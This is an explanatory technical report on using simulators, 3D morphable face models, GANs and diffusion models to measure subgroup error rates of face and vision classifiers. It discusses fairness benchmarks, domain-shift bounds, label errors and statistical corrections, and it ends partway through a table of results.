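# Using simulators and generative models to find subgroups on which face and vision classifiers perform poorly

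## Subgroup accuracy and why testers generate images

A vision classifier is a program that assigns a label to an image, such as "face" or "no face", "woman" or "man", "pedestrian" or "lamp post". A face recogniser takes two images and decides whether they show the same person. Developers usually summarise the quality of such a program as a single accuracy figure, the share of test images it gets right. To find out whom the program fails, testers measure accuracy separately for each subgroup, a set of images with the same attribute values, such as faces of older women in side view. Since the late 2010s, some testers have made their test images with graphics software or generative models instead of collecting them, because these tools can produce faces and scenes that are rare or missing in photograph collections. This report calls any program under test the target model.

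A single overall error rate can hide poor performance on a small subgroup. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, and 200 of them (2%) belong to one subgroup. The target model gets 30% of the subgroup's images wrong and 2% of the others. That makes 60 errors plus 196, a total error of 2.56%. If the model had done as well on the subgroup as on the other images, the total would have been 2.00%. An error rate fifteen times higher in the subgroup therefore raises the total by only about half a percentage point. In general, the overall error is $\sum_g w_g e_g$, where $e_g$ is the error in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the test set, which the people who assembled the set determined, knowingly or not.

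### Testing with collected photographs

The best-known demonstration came from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, who tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in the spring of 2017. Existing benchmarks did not suit the purpose. In IJB-A, a US government face set, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people. So they assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark: official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The error rates, in percent, were:

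| Classifier | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The total error rate also depends on the mix of groups in the benchmark. Weighting Microsoft's error rates for the four groups by their shares of IJB-A lowers its total error from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

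Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the results by looking at the 437 South African portraits alone, which include both skin groups and have consistent pose and lighting. All of the Microsoft classifier's errors on these portraits were on darker women. They did not conclude that skin colour was the cause, since darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data. The products are also nine years old, so the table is evidence about the method more than about anything now on sale.

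Photograph sets have since improved. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 sets that researchers had used for fairness tests. Only four mentioned consent, and their makers had withdrawn seven. The paper also introduced Sony AI's FHIBE, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas, who reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Casual Conversations v2, an earlier set made with consent, has more people (5,567) but shows them mostly indoors, facing the camera, from the shoulders up.

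On FHIBE, models more often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the weakest subgroup varied between models, so one model's weak subgroup is a poor guide to another's. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with skin type II, while another detector, MTCNN, did worst on men of European ancestry with type IV and best on women of African ancestry with type II.

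The main public source for face recognition is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. A recogniser's false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts as the same person, and its false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs it rejects. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives each algorithm's best and worst false match rate over 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands, two sexes). For these rates, each algorithm uses one threshold for everybody, and both people in a pair come from the same group.

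An algorithm's false match rate can differ more than 200-fold between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that an algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women up to 20, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Even small rates matter when a system searches a database, because each search involves many comparisons. In a toy example from NIST, the false match rate among women is 1 in 100,000 and the database holds 20,000 women, so nearly a fifth of searches for women who are not in the database return a false match.

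Across leading algorithms, NIST finds that demographic groups differ much more in their rates of false matches than of missed matches. False matches are more common among Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, with exceptions, and some algorithms show little sensitivity to demographics. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, for instance when a camera under-exposes dark skin or is set too low for a tall person, while false matches occur even in pristine portraits.

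Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, described leading algorithms in the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition* as reliable within a "capture envelope" of pose, light and image quality, but still listed demographics as a caveat. Both kinds of error rise as the head turns away from the camera. But the public false match figures by group come from frontal portraits, and NIST says that the effect of poor image quality on the differences between groups "remains to be fully characterized". The public tables therefore don't show how well an algorithm performs on, say, older West African women in half profile under a street lamp.

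### What makes photographs hard to use

Six attributes with four levels each define $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations, or cells. The attributes might be age, skin tone, hair length, yaw (how far the head turns left or right), lighting and expression. Collecting 100 photographs per cell would take 409,600 photographs if people were spread evenly across the cells, but they are not. The whole FHIBE dataset would supply an average of two or three images per cell.

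FHIBE's images are spread unevenly across subgroups. Its categories for age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone give 3,600 possible combinations, but only 1,234 contain any images. Among those, the median is 9 images and the largest has 1,129. Hutiri and Hoag explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the plan was a roughly uniform spread over 50 broader groups, but crowdsourcing left older people and people with lighter skin under-represented. With only nine images, a classifier that fails on one in ten faces from a subgroup still has a 39% chance of getting all nine right. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they considered only those with at least ten people.

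Larger cells would not cure the second problem, which is that attributes occur together. In the Pilot Parliaments portraits, as Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, observe, very few men have long hair and almost no light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that took short hair as a sign of a man would therefore make its mistakes on darker women, and a table by skin colour would present them as an effect of skin. Hair length is here a confounder: an attribute that changes along with the one under study and may be the real cause of the error. (Their own matched synthetic faces led them to a different diagnosis from the benchmark's.)

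Detailed labels can partly address confounding. In tests of person detectors, Xiang and colleagues found higher accuracy for darker skin on FHIBE and higher accuracy for lighter skin on FACET, an earlier dataset from Meta. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, the difference on FHIBE was no longer statistically significant when they kept only images in which most of the body was visible, so the detector probably had difficulty with hidden limbs. But this method works only for confounders that have been labeled, and each restriction removes images, which again leaves some subgroups with few images.

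Collecting photographs is also expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and released 10,318 of them. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total is roughly $74 per released image, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Recruiters also had to leave out residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Illinois.

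To test face recognisers, testers must also establish who is in each image. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, spent 200 hours labelling web photographs by hand to validate an automatic method that needs no such labels. They point out that NIST keeps its test images secret and does not test cloud services. When they tested five cloud services, they found lower accuracy for Asian women. They think testers need both synthetic images and photographs for now.

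### Four kinds of generator

A generator is any program that makes test images from inputs the tester chooses. The oldest kind is the simulator, a graphics program that computes a picture from explicit settings for geometry, material, light and camera. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018) uses one that renders an avatar in a room, with six continuous settings: skin type, skin age, head pitch, head yaw, how far the mouth opens and how far the eyes close. The tester can set the yaw to exactly 60 degrees without changing anything else in the scene. However, a simulator can only show variation that its artists built. Changing the skin type of a single avatar produces the same head in many colours, whereas real people differ in more than skin colour. Rendered skin or hair may also look wrong in ways that affect the target model's output.

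A 3D morphable face model puts statistics in place of the artist's head. Its makers scan many real faces, align the scans point by point, and compute the average face together with the main ways in which faces depart from it. A new face shape is then

$$S = \bar{S} + \sum_i \alpha_i s_i,$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average shape, each $s_i$ is one pattern of variation, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are free to choose. Colour works the same way. Testers can draw random weights for thousands of different faces and render each one at whatever pose and light they like. The weights seldom correspond to a word such as "older", however. Many of these models also cover only the surface of the face, so hair, glasses and background have to come from somewhere else, and a model learned from a narrow group of people will produce a narrow range of faces.

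In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network learns to make images while a second tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, the first network is a function $G$ that turns a vector of numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The space of all such vectors is called the latent space. Unlike a simulator, a GAN has no explicit settings for geometry or lighting. Nearby vectors give similar faces, but usually no single number in $z$ controls hair length, so testers have to find a direction in the latent space that does.

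Balakrishnan and colleagues did so with StyleGAN2, from the best-known family of face GANs. They sampled faces, had people rate each one for attributes such as age and skin colour, and fitted a linear model that predicts a rating from $z$. This model defines a flat boundary in latent space, and the vector $n$ perpendicular to it is the attribute direction, so $G(z + tn)$ shows more of the attribute as $t$ grows. Other attributes can change at the same time, because the generator learned the correlations between attributes in its training photographs. Those photographs came from Flickr, so StyleGAN2 tended to generate Caucasian-looking faces. Generating faces also doesn't entirely remove the privacy concern, because the generator was trained on photographs of real people.

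A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description, or prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the prompt. This gives testers the widest choice of images, such as a bus in fog or a seventy-year-old woman by candlelight, without having to prepare a 3D model or an attribute direction. But the model fills in details the prompt doesn't specify, such as clothing, background and often age or skin tone, from associations in its training data. Changing one word can therefore change much of the picture. The model may also leave out something the prompt specified.

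Testers have to distinguish the intended label, which is the attribute value or class they requested, from what the image shows. The two rarely differ in a simulator, but they may with a GAN or a diffusion model. An apparent failure can then be a correct prediction on an image that doesn't match its intended label. A synthetic face has no real age or gender to check against, so Balakrishnan and colleagues ask human observers what they see and score the target model against their answers.

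### The test loop

The procedure is much the same for all these generators. The tester chooses settings $\theta$, the generator produces an image $s(\theta)$, and the target model returns its output. A loss function then compares the output with the label and returns 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* writes the whole chain as $\mathrm{Loss}(s(\theta))$. Averaging over the $n_g$ images of a subgroup gives its estimated error:

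$$\hat{e}_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathrm{Loss}(s(\theta_i)).$$

For a face recogniser the unit is a pair of images, and the tester averages same-person and different-person pairs separately.

A tester who renders 100 heads at seven yaw angles under four kinds of light to test a face detector gets 2,800 images, 100 for each of the 28 combinations of angle and light. Because every head appears in every combination, lighting cannot confound comparisons between angles. If the detector misses 10% of the faces in one combination, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and rendering 300 more heads for that combination halves it. More renders cannot show how well that 10% miss rate predicts the detector's performance on photographs.

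This loop measures subgroups that the tester has already named, so it helps less when nobody suspects the right one. For example, on the real photographs in FHIBE, face-parsing models, which mark each pixel as skin, hair, nose and so on, did worse on older people. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the gap to grey or white facial hair only after examining the pattern of errors. Finding a subgroup this way means starting from the failures and looking for what they have in common, which yields a description such as "men with grey beards". The tester still needs to measure that group's error rate on a new set of images, because the worst of several hundred candidate groups will look bad partly by luck.

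## When a failure on generated images says something about real people and scenes

A detector that misses 30% of generated profile faces might miss 30% of real ones, or only 3%. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) sets out the conditions that must hold for failures in a simulator to carry over to photographs.

### Real risk and simulated risk

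They start from a list of factors $\psi$ that produce a photograph: who is in front of the camera, the pose, the light, the lens and everything else that shapes the picture. Testers know some of these factors and not others. If $a$ describes how often each combination occurs in the world, the real risk of a target model $f$ is its expected loss

$$R_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{\psi \sim a}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p(x,y \mid \psi)}\big[L(f(x), y)\big],$$

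where $p(x,y \mid \psi)$ is the distribution of images $x$ and correct labels $y$ under those factors. With a 0-or-1 loss, this is simply the error rate. The simulated risk has generator settings $\theta$ in place of real factors, and a distribution $q$ of generated images in place of photographs:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q(x,y \mid \theta)}\big[L(f(x), y)\big].$$

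The two risks can differ because the tester chose different proportions ($b$ instead of $a$) or because the generator makes different pictures ($q$ instead of $p$). Reweighting can correct for the proportions but not for the pictures.

For the pictures, Ruiz and colleagues assume that each setting $\theta$ corresponds to some real factors $\psi = \tau(\theta)$, and they require that losses at matched settings usually be close:

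$$\Pr\big[\,|L_{\text{sim}} - L_{\text{real}}| < \varepsilon\,\big] > 1 - \delta,$$

with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both small. They call this "a moderately strong assumption". For 0-or-1 losses it is stronger than subgroup testing needs. Suppose a model errs on 10% of images at some setting, real and generated alike. Two images drawn independently then give different losses 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$), even though the simulator is perfect. To estimate a subgroup's error rate, it is enough that the average loss over its generated images is close to the average over its real ones. A tester who only wants to know which of two subgroups fares worse needs less again. If generated images add 8 percentage points of error to both, the comparison still stands.

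Nobody can check the condition image by image. Ruiz and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to find a real face arbitrarily close to a given simulated one, because face shape and texture have so many dimensions. They tested the link for head pose, which a program can estimate from real photographs.

### Why the general bound gives so little

Ruiz and colleagues also cite a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier $h$ with two classes, it bounds the error on real images, $\epsilon_p(h)$, by the error on generated ones, $\epsilon_q(h)$, plus two further terms:

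$$\epsilon_p(h) \le \epsilon_q(h) + d_1(q,p) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_p|g_q - g_p|,\ \mathbb{E}_q|g_q - g_p|\big\}.$$

Here $g_p$ and $g_q$ are the correct labelling rules for the two kinds of image, so the last term is small if a woman's face counts as a woman's face in both. The middle term, the variation divergence, is

$$d_1(q,p) = 2 \sup_B \big|\Pr\nolimits_q[B] - \Pr\nolimits_p[B]\big|.$$

This quantity is twice the largest difference, over all possible sets of images $B$, between the probability that a generated image is in $B$ and the probability that a photograph is.

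This term is nearly always too big for the bound to be useful. The best possible program for telling generated images from photographs, tested on equal numbers of each, has an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}d_1$. If that accuracy is 75%, $d_1$ is 1 and the bound allows any real error. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a tighter proof that needs only half of $d_1$. But if the program is right 95% of the time, even the tighter bound allows a real error of 95% when the simulated error is 5%.

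Current generators have this problem too. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to separate photographs from the output of four recent models (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0). Its accuracy was below 100% but high enough to suggest that real and generated images may barely overlap. Yet for models trained only on synthetic data, the paper found that error on synthetic images gave at least a rough indication of error on real ones, so testing on synthetic images can be useful even when the bound is not.

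Mohri points out in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* that, for one fixed classifier and one labelling rule, the difference between the two error rates is exactly $|Q(A) - P(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of images the classifier gets wrong and $Q$ and $P$ give that set's probability among generated and real images. The slack comes from a single step in the proof, which replaces $A$ with the set whose two probabilities differ most. Suppose a renderer gets skin pores wrong in every image. A program that looks at pores can separate generated from real images perfectly, so $d_1$ reaches its maximum of 2, but a gender classifier that ignores pores may have the same error rate on both.

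Ben-David and colleagues call $d_1$ overly strict and impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a divergence that considers only sets on which a given class of classifiers can disagree. This helps with the problem they were working on, choosing a classifier to train. Ruiz and colleagues instead want to know about particular failures of a model already trained on real images.

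A tester who has found a failure also needs a lower bound on the classifier's error on real data. Swapping the two distributions in the theorem gives one, but when the divergence is near its maximum, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The mismatch between generated and real images can be much larger within a subgroup than overall. Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of both the real and the generated images. Even if the probability of any set of images differs by at most 2 percentage points between the real and generated distributions, the subgroup's generated images could have nothing in common with its real ones. A good overall match is therefore no evidence of a good match within a small subgroup. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, recommends checking a generator's fidelity separately for each subgroup.

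### Four assumptions about the images

No useful theorem guarantees that a classifier's failure on generated images will also occur on real ones, so testers have to check several assumptions for their own generator. The main ones are that each image matches its intended label, that only the chosen attribute changes, that the generator can reproduce the subgroup's real variety, and that artefacts affect all subgroups equally.

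Wrong labels can create a difference between groups out of nothing. Take a task with two classes, a classifier with true error $e$, and a generator that produces the wrong class at rate $m$. When the image contradicts its intended label, the test counts a correct prediction as an error and an incorrect one as a success. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error is

$$m(1-e) + (1-m)e.$$

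Now let the classifier have the same 5% error in two groups, while the generator mislabels 2% of one and 10% of the other:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong intended labels ($m$) | 2% | 10% |
| Correct predictions counted as errors | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Incorrect predictions counted as errors | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Measured error | 6.8% | 14.0% |

The measured error rate is twice as high for group B, but the classifier does not actually perform worse on that group. About two thirds of group B's apparent failures are correct predictions, so an engineer who looked through them for a common cause would mostly be examining the generator's errors.

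Anyone who knows $m$ can recover the true error rate, $e = (\text{measured error} - m)/(1 - 2m)$, but $m$ has to be known for each group. McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, asked five people to label the gender of 400 GAN faces, 50 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The majority disagreed with the intended gender on seven images, or 1.75%. That overall rate is low, but if all seven were in one group of 50, the rate for that group would be 14%, and even a group with no disagreements could have a true rate of nearly 6%.

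The more thorough remedy is to score the classifier against human labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues mostly avoided using a trained classifier as the labeller, because its biases would affect the results. They needed about 520,000 human annotations at 1.2 cents each, roughly $6,000 in all, and crowdworkers finished them in about ten hours.

Errors in the subgroup attribute instead hide real gaps. Suppose a classifier fails on 20% of older women and 5% of younger women, but 30% of the faces the tester requested as "older" look young. The measured error for older women is then $0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 15.5\%$.

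Unrequested changes are harder to notice. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened the hair of male faces, their generator often added a beard. They suspect that long hair did not raise the error rate for men because the beards helped the classifier recognize them as male. Their annotators had recorded facial hair, so they could adjust for it in a regression. But nobody had recorded earrings, which the generator tended to add when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman would do better on those faces than on real women without earrings, so the test would understate its error.

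A generator may also produce too narrow a range of faces for a subgroup. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, generated people from 18 ancestry groups and removed any who looked too much like someone already in the set. With one generator, this removed 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European ones. Groups whose faces were more alike also had higher false match rates, with a correlation of 0.71. This is consistent with the generator causing part of the measured bias, since a recogniser will confuse faces that are nearly the same. When Geradts repeated the test with a second generator, the differences between groups were about half as large but in the same direction, which also held on real faces.

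For a classifier, low variety in the generated images is more likely to hide a problem. If every generated woman over 70 has short grey hair and a neutral expression, the test will miss errors the classifier makes on women over 70 who look different. Low variety also makes the sample effectively smaller, because 1,000 near-copies of 50 faces contain little more information than 50 images.

Testers can cause a similar narrowing when they clean their data. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin tone or hair length, leaving 5,713 of 8,000 images. This made the labels more trustworthy, but the results no longer cover people of medium skin tone or ambiguous appearance. Balakrishnan and colleagues also say they have no tool for finding which faces a generator cannot produce.

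Artefacts, the visible or invisible flaws of generated images, leave the gap between two subgroups' error rates unchanged only if they add the same amount to each rate. Suppose the real error rates are 2% and 4%. If artefacts add 5 points to each, the measured rates are 7% and 9%, and the gap is still 2 points. If they triple each rate, the measured rates are 6% and 12%, which keeps the order right but triples the gap. McDuff and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in how people rated the quality of their images. That is some evidence that artefacts affect the groups equally, but a neural network can react to flaws that people don't see.

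Generated images can be far easier to classify than real ones, even when they contain artefacts. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), classifiers trained on images from Qwen scored 97.9% on more images from the same generator and 9.9% on photographs. That gap is extreme because the classifiers were trained on the generator's own output. In *What's in Common?* (2025), by contrast, models that take both images and text generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, perhaps because of oddities such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

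### Flagged subgroups and chance

Even a generator that met all these assumptions would produce false alarms. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 subgroups with 50 images each, and the target model's true error rate is 10% in every one. The number of errors in a subgroup follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. The probability of 13 or more errors is 0.001, so about one subgroup will show an error rate of 26% or higher by chance. About 25 will show at least 20%, twice the true rate. A tester who reports the worst subgroup and its measured error rate would be reporting a weakness that doesn't exist.

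One response is to demand stronger evidence by using the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 subgroups below 5%. The tester would then flag only subgroups with at least 16 errors out of 50. But a subgroup with a true error rate of 20% would reach that threshold only about 3% of the time, so the tester would miss almost all the weaknesses worth finding.

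Fresh images work better, and a generator can make them easily. The tester uses the first 50 images to pick suspect subgroups, sets those images aside, and makes, say, 400 new ones for each subgroup picked. The old images can't count toward the new error rate because the tester chose the subgroup for the errors in them. On the new images, a subgroup with a true error rate of 10% will have a measured rate of roughly 7% to 13%, and a truly weak one will stand out. The new images should contain new faces or scenes, since more renders of the same heads would repeat the same luck. This check deals only with chance, because a generator that mislabels the subgroup will mislabel the new images too.

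### Failures found by searching

Some testers use an algorithm to search for settings on which the model fails, instead of sampling settings at random. The resulting failure count is not an error rate, because the average is taken over the settings the algorithm selected rather than over the proportions $b$. Ruiz and colleagues report that a face recogniser was 99% accurate on randomly drawn synthetic identities and 36% accurate when they searched for failures. Both figures are correct, but the second means that 64 of 100 searches, each allowed up to 200 iterations, ended in a failure.

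Such a figure depends heavily on the number of tries. A model that fails on 1% of random settings will fail at least once in 87% of runs of 200 random draws, so its accuracy by this measure is 13% even without a targeted search. A search can establish that failures exist and suggest what they look like. To learn how common they are, the tester has to define the suspected region as a subgroup and sample from it without regard to whether the model fails.

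Searches also make the labelling problem worse. An algorithm rewarded for failures will be drawn to the settings at which the generator goes wrong.

### From subgroup errors to a population

Even if the error estimate for each subgroup is sound, the plain average of these estimates reflects the tester's design, which usually gives rare conditions as many images as common ones. To estimate the error for a real population, the tester uses the weighted sum $\sum_g w_g e_g$, where $e_g$ is the error on subgroup $g$ and $w_g$ is that subgroup's share of the population rather than of the test set.

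Suppose a face detector misses 1% of frontal faces, 6% of half profiles and 35% of full profiles. Its error is 14% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Its estimated error is 1.2% at a passport gate where 97% of faces are frontal and 3% are in half profile, and 11.8% for a street camera with 30% frontal faces, 45% half profiles and 25% full profiles. The same subgroup errors can be used to estimate the overall error in many places, which Balakrishnan and colleagues claim as an advantage of their method.

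The shares have to come from real data, such as a census or a sample of camera footage. Whatever varies within a subgroup must also match the real setting. If the simulated profiles are all well lit and the street is dark, weighting by pose won't correct for the difference in lighting. Testers can reweight the factors they know about and have varied, but not the ones that Ruiz and colleagues class as unknown.

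### Recent work on estimating real performance

A good synthetic test set can replace a real one for comparing the overall performance of face recognisers. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 12 synthetic and 7 real face sets. The best two synthetic sets ranked the models much as the real sets did, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, but ControlFace10k, a set designed for testing, had a correlation of −0.52. Sets that were statistically very unlike photographs did badly, but among the better sets, closeness to photographs did not predict which would rank models best. These results concern overall rankings, so they don't show whether synthetic sets are as reliable for subgroups.

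The closest test of subgroup estimates comes from medicine. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether synthetic chest scans could reveal how well COVID-19 classifiers perform by age and sex. On the main accuracy score, the synthetic scans ranked the subgroups exactly as a reference set of 71,037 real scan slices did, while the ranking from a smaller real test set had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference. The synthetic scans were less reliable for estimating the scores themselves. For subgroups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the smaller real set, the synthetic scores were off by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.18 for the real ones. For larger subgroups, the synthetic scores were off by 0.18 and the real ones by 0.07.

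This result is encouraging for rare groups, but two details weaken it. The generator was trained on about 72% of the slices from which both real test sets came, so much of the reference data was also its training data. And a separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only about a third of the synthetic scans, compared with a fifth by chance. The generator gets the age wrong so often that it is hard to credit it with the perfect ranking by age and sex.

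If a tester has at least a few real images, a method called prediction-powered inference can correct the synthetic estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots, using $n$ tests run both in reality and in simulation and a larger number $N$ run in simulation only:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\text{real}_i - \text{sim}_i).$$

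Suppose a model fails on 14% of 10,000 generated images. The tester also has 100 photographs, each with a generated counterpart, and the model fails on 8 of the photographs and 13 of the counterparts. The failure rate is 5 points higher on the counterparts, so the corrected estimate for real photographs is $14 - 5 = 9\%$. If the model fails on the counterparts of all 8 photographs it fails on, the standard error of this estimate is 2.2 points, compared with 2.7 points using the photographs alone.

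The gain grows as the real and simulated results in each pair agree more closely. In *Sim2Val* (2025), a study of automated driving, 138 paired runs plus 781 simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real runs. The real and simulated measurements, such as the distance to the nearest car, had a correlation above 0.9. Generated faces may not match individual photographs that closely, and a 0-or-1 error contains less information than a distance.

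For a subgroup with no photographs at all, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) offers a way to use generated images. It starts from the point that synthetic data support conclusions about the real world only under some assumption linking the two. It proposes measuring how wrong the synthetic data were on earlier tasks for which real data exist, and widening the confidence interval accordingly. The method was tested on opinion surveys and AI evaluations, but it is easy to apply to image subgroups. Suppose generated images give a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 14% for a subgroup's error, and that on 30 other subgroups with plenty of photographs, synthetic and real error differed by at most 5 percentage points in nine cases out of ten. The widened interval runs from 5% to 19% and, apart from a small-sample correction, has a confidence of at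 least 85%.

The guarantee requires the new subgroup to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, as if drawn at random from the same pool. A subgroup without photographs may well not meet this requirement, because the generator's training data probably included few such people and the generator may be unusually bad at depicting them. Measuring the differences on the least photographed groups that still have enough real images would make the comparison fairer and probably widen the interval.

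## Varying pose and light with 3D face models

In a controlled sweep, the tester changes one setting in small steps, keeps everything else fixed and records the error rate at each step. 3D morphable face models suit sweeps of pose and light because the person, the angle of the head and the lighting are separate inputs. The tester can therefore turn the head without changing the face itself, which is not guaranteed with a GAN.

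### From scans to a new face

A raw 3D scan is a mesh, a surface of small triangles that meet at points called vertices. Two scans have different numbers of vertices in different places, so averaging them directly makes no sense. Software therefore bends one template mesh to fit each scan in turn. The scans are then in correspondence, which means that they have the same vertices and each vertex marks the same point on every face. Vertex 1,000, for example, might always be the tip of the nose. Booth, Roussos and colleagues (2017) point out in *Large Scale 3D Morphable Models* that for smooth areas such as the cheek, it is hard even to define which points correspond.

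The University of Basel's face model, first released in 2009, is the one behind the experiments below. Paysan, Knothe and colleagues, in *A 3D Face Model for Pose and Illumination Invariant Face Recognition*, describe its construction. Each face has 53,490 vertices, so its shape is a list of 160,470 coordinates, and a second list of the same length holds the red, green and blue values of the skin at each vertex. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the scanned shapes differ most, the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most after that, and so on. The formula for a new face, the average plus weighted patterns of variation, then becomes

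$$S = \bar{S} + \sum_{i=1}^{199} \alpha_i \sigma_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $u_i$ is a component and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the scans along it, so each weight $\alpha_i$ is a number of standard deviations. Random weights follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the tip of the nose lies 100 mm in front of the head's axis on the average face. One standard deviation of the first component moves it forward by 1.5 mm, and one standard deviation of the second moves it back by 0.5 mm. With weights of 1.2 and −2, and all the others at zero, the tip lies at $100 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 102.8$ mm. The same two weights also move all the other vertices of the face.

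The model has 199 components because it comes from 200 scans, and 200 points define a space of at most 199 dimensions, just as two points define a line and three define a plane. Every face the model can make is therefore a weighted mixture of the 200 scanned faces, where some weights can be negative. The model also treats shape and colour as independent, so random draws can pair any face shape with any skin colour. This removes a confounder but also produces combinations that may be rare among real people.

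### From a mesh to an image

The program sets the pose by rotating the mesh. Turning the head by 30 degrees puts the example's nose tip 51 mm to the side and 89 mm in front of the axis. A pinhole camera model then projects each vertex onto the image. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$, with $Z$ its distance from the camera, lands at $(fX/Z, fY/Z)$, where $f$ is the focal length. Dividing by $Z$ makes nearer parts look larger, which matters for close-ups. The survey *3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Smith and colleagues, 2019) notes that ignoring this effect at selfie distance misplaces facial landmarks by about 6% of the distance between the eyes.

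For the light, most of these programs treat skin as perfectly matte. A matte surface scatters light equally in all directions, so its brightness depends only on its own colour and on the light that reaches it. If the lamps are far away, that light depends only on the direction $n$ in which the surface faces. The program approximates it with spherical harmonics, a set of smooth patterns on a sphere:

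$$I_c = a_c \sum_{k=1}^{9} \gamma_{c,k} H_k(n).$$

In this formula, $c$ stands for red, green or blue, $a_c$ is the skin's own colour, and the $\gamma$ values describe the lighting. The first pattern $H_1$ is the same in every direction, the next three get brighter towards one side, and the other five add finer variation. Nine numbers for each of three colours make 27 lighting parameters, which capture about 98% of the effect of any distant lighting on a matte surface.

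The formula does not check whether anything stands between the lamp and the skin, so the nose throws no shadow on the cheek.

### Training sets with chosen gaps

Paysan and colleagues had suggested using such renderings to find the limits of face analysis programs. Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, used them to study how those limits arise. They trained their own networks on rendered faces that excluded chosen poses or lighting conditions, then tested them on the full range.

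Their generator uses the 2017 version of the Basel model, with 199 components each for shape and colour from 200 neutral scans, and 100 for expression from 160 further scans. They drew random weights for 30 synthetic people. AlexNet and VGG-16, two standard image networks of the time, then learned from scratch to identify which of the 30 an image showed, a task on which guessing succeeds 3.3% of the time. Only the yaw angle and the direction of one light varied. The test images covered yaw from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of about 5.6 degrees, each over 50 backgrounds. The overall recognition rates, in percent, were:

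| Training images | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All yaw angles, equally often | 99.98 | 99.44 |
| All yaw angles, mostly near frontal | 99.23 | 98.97 |
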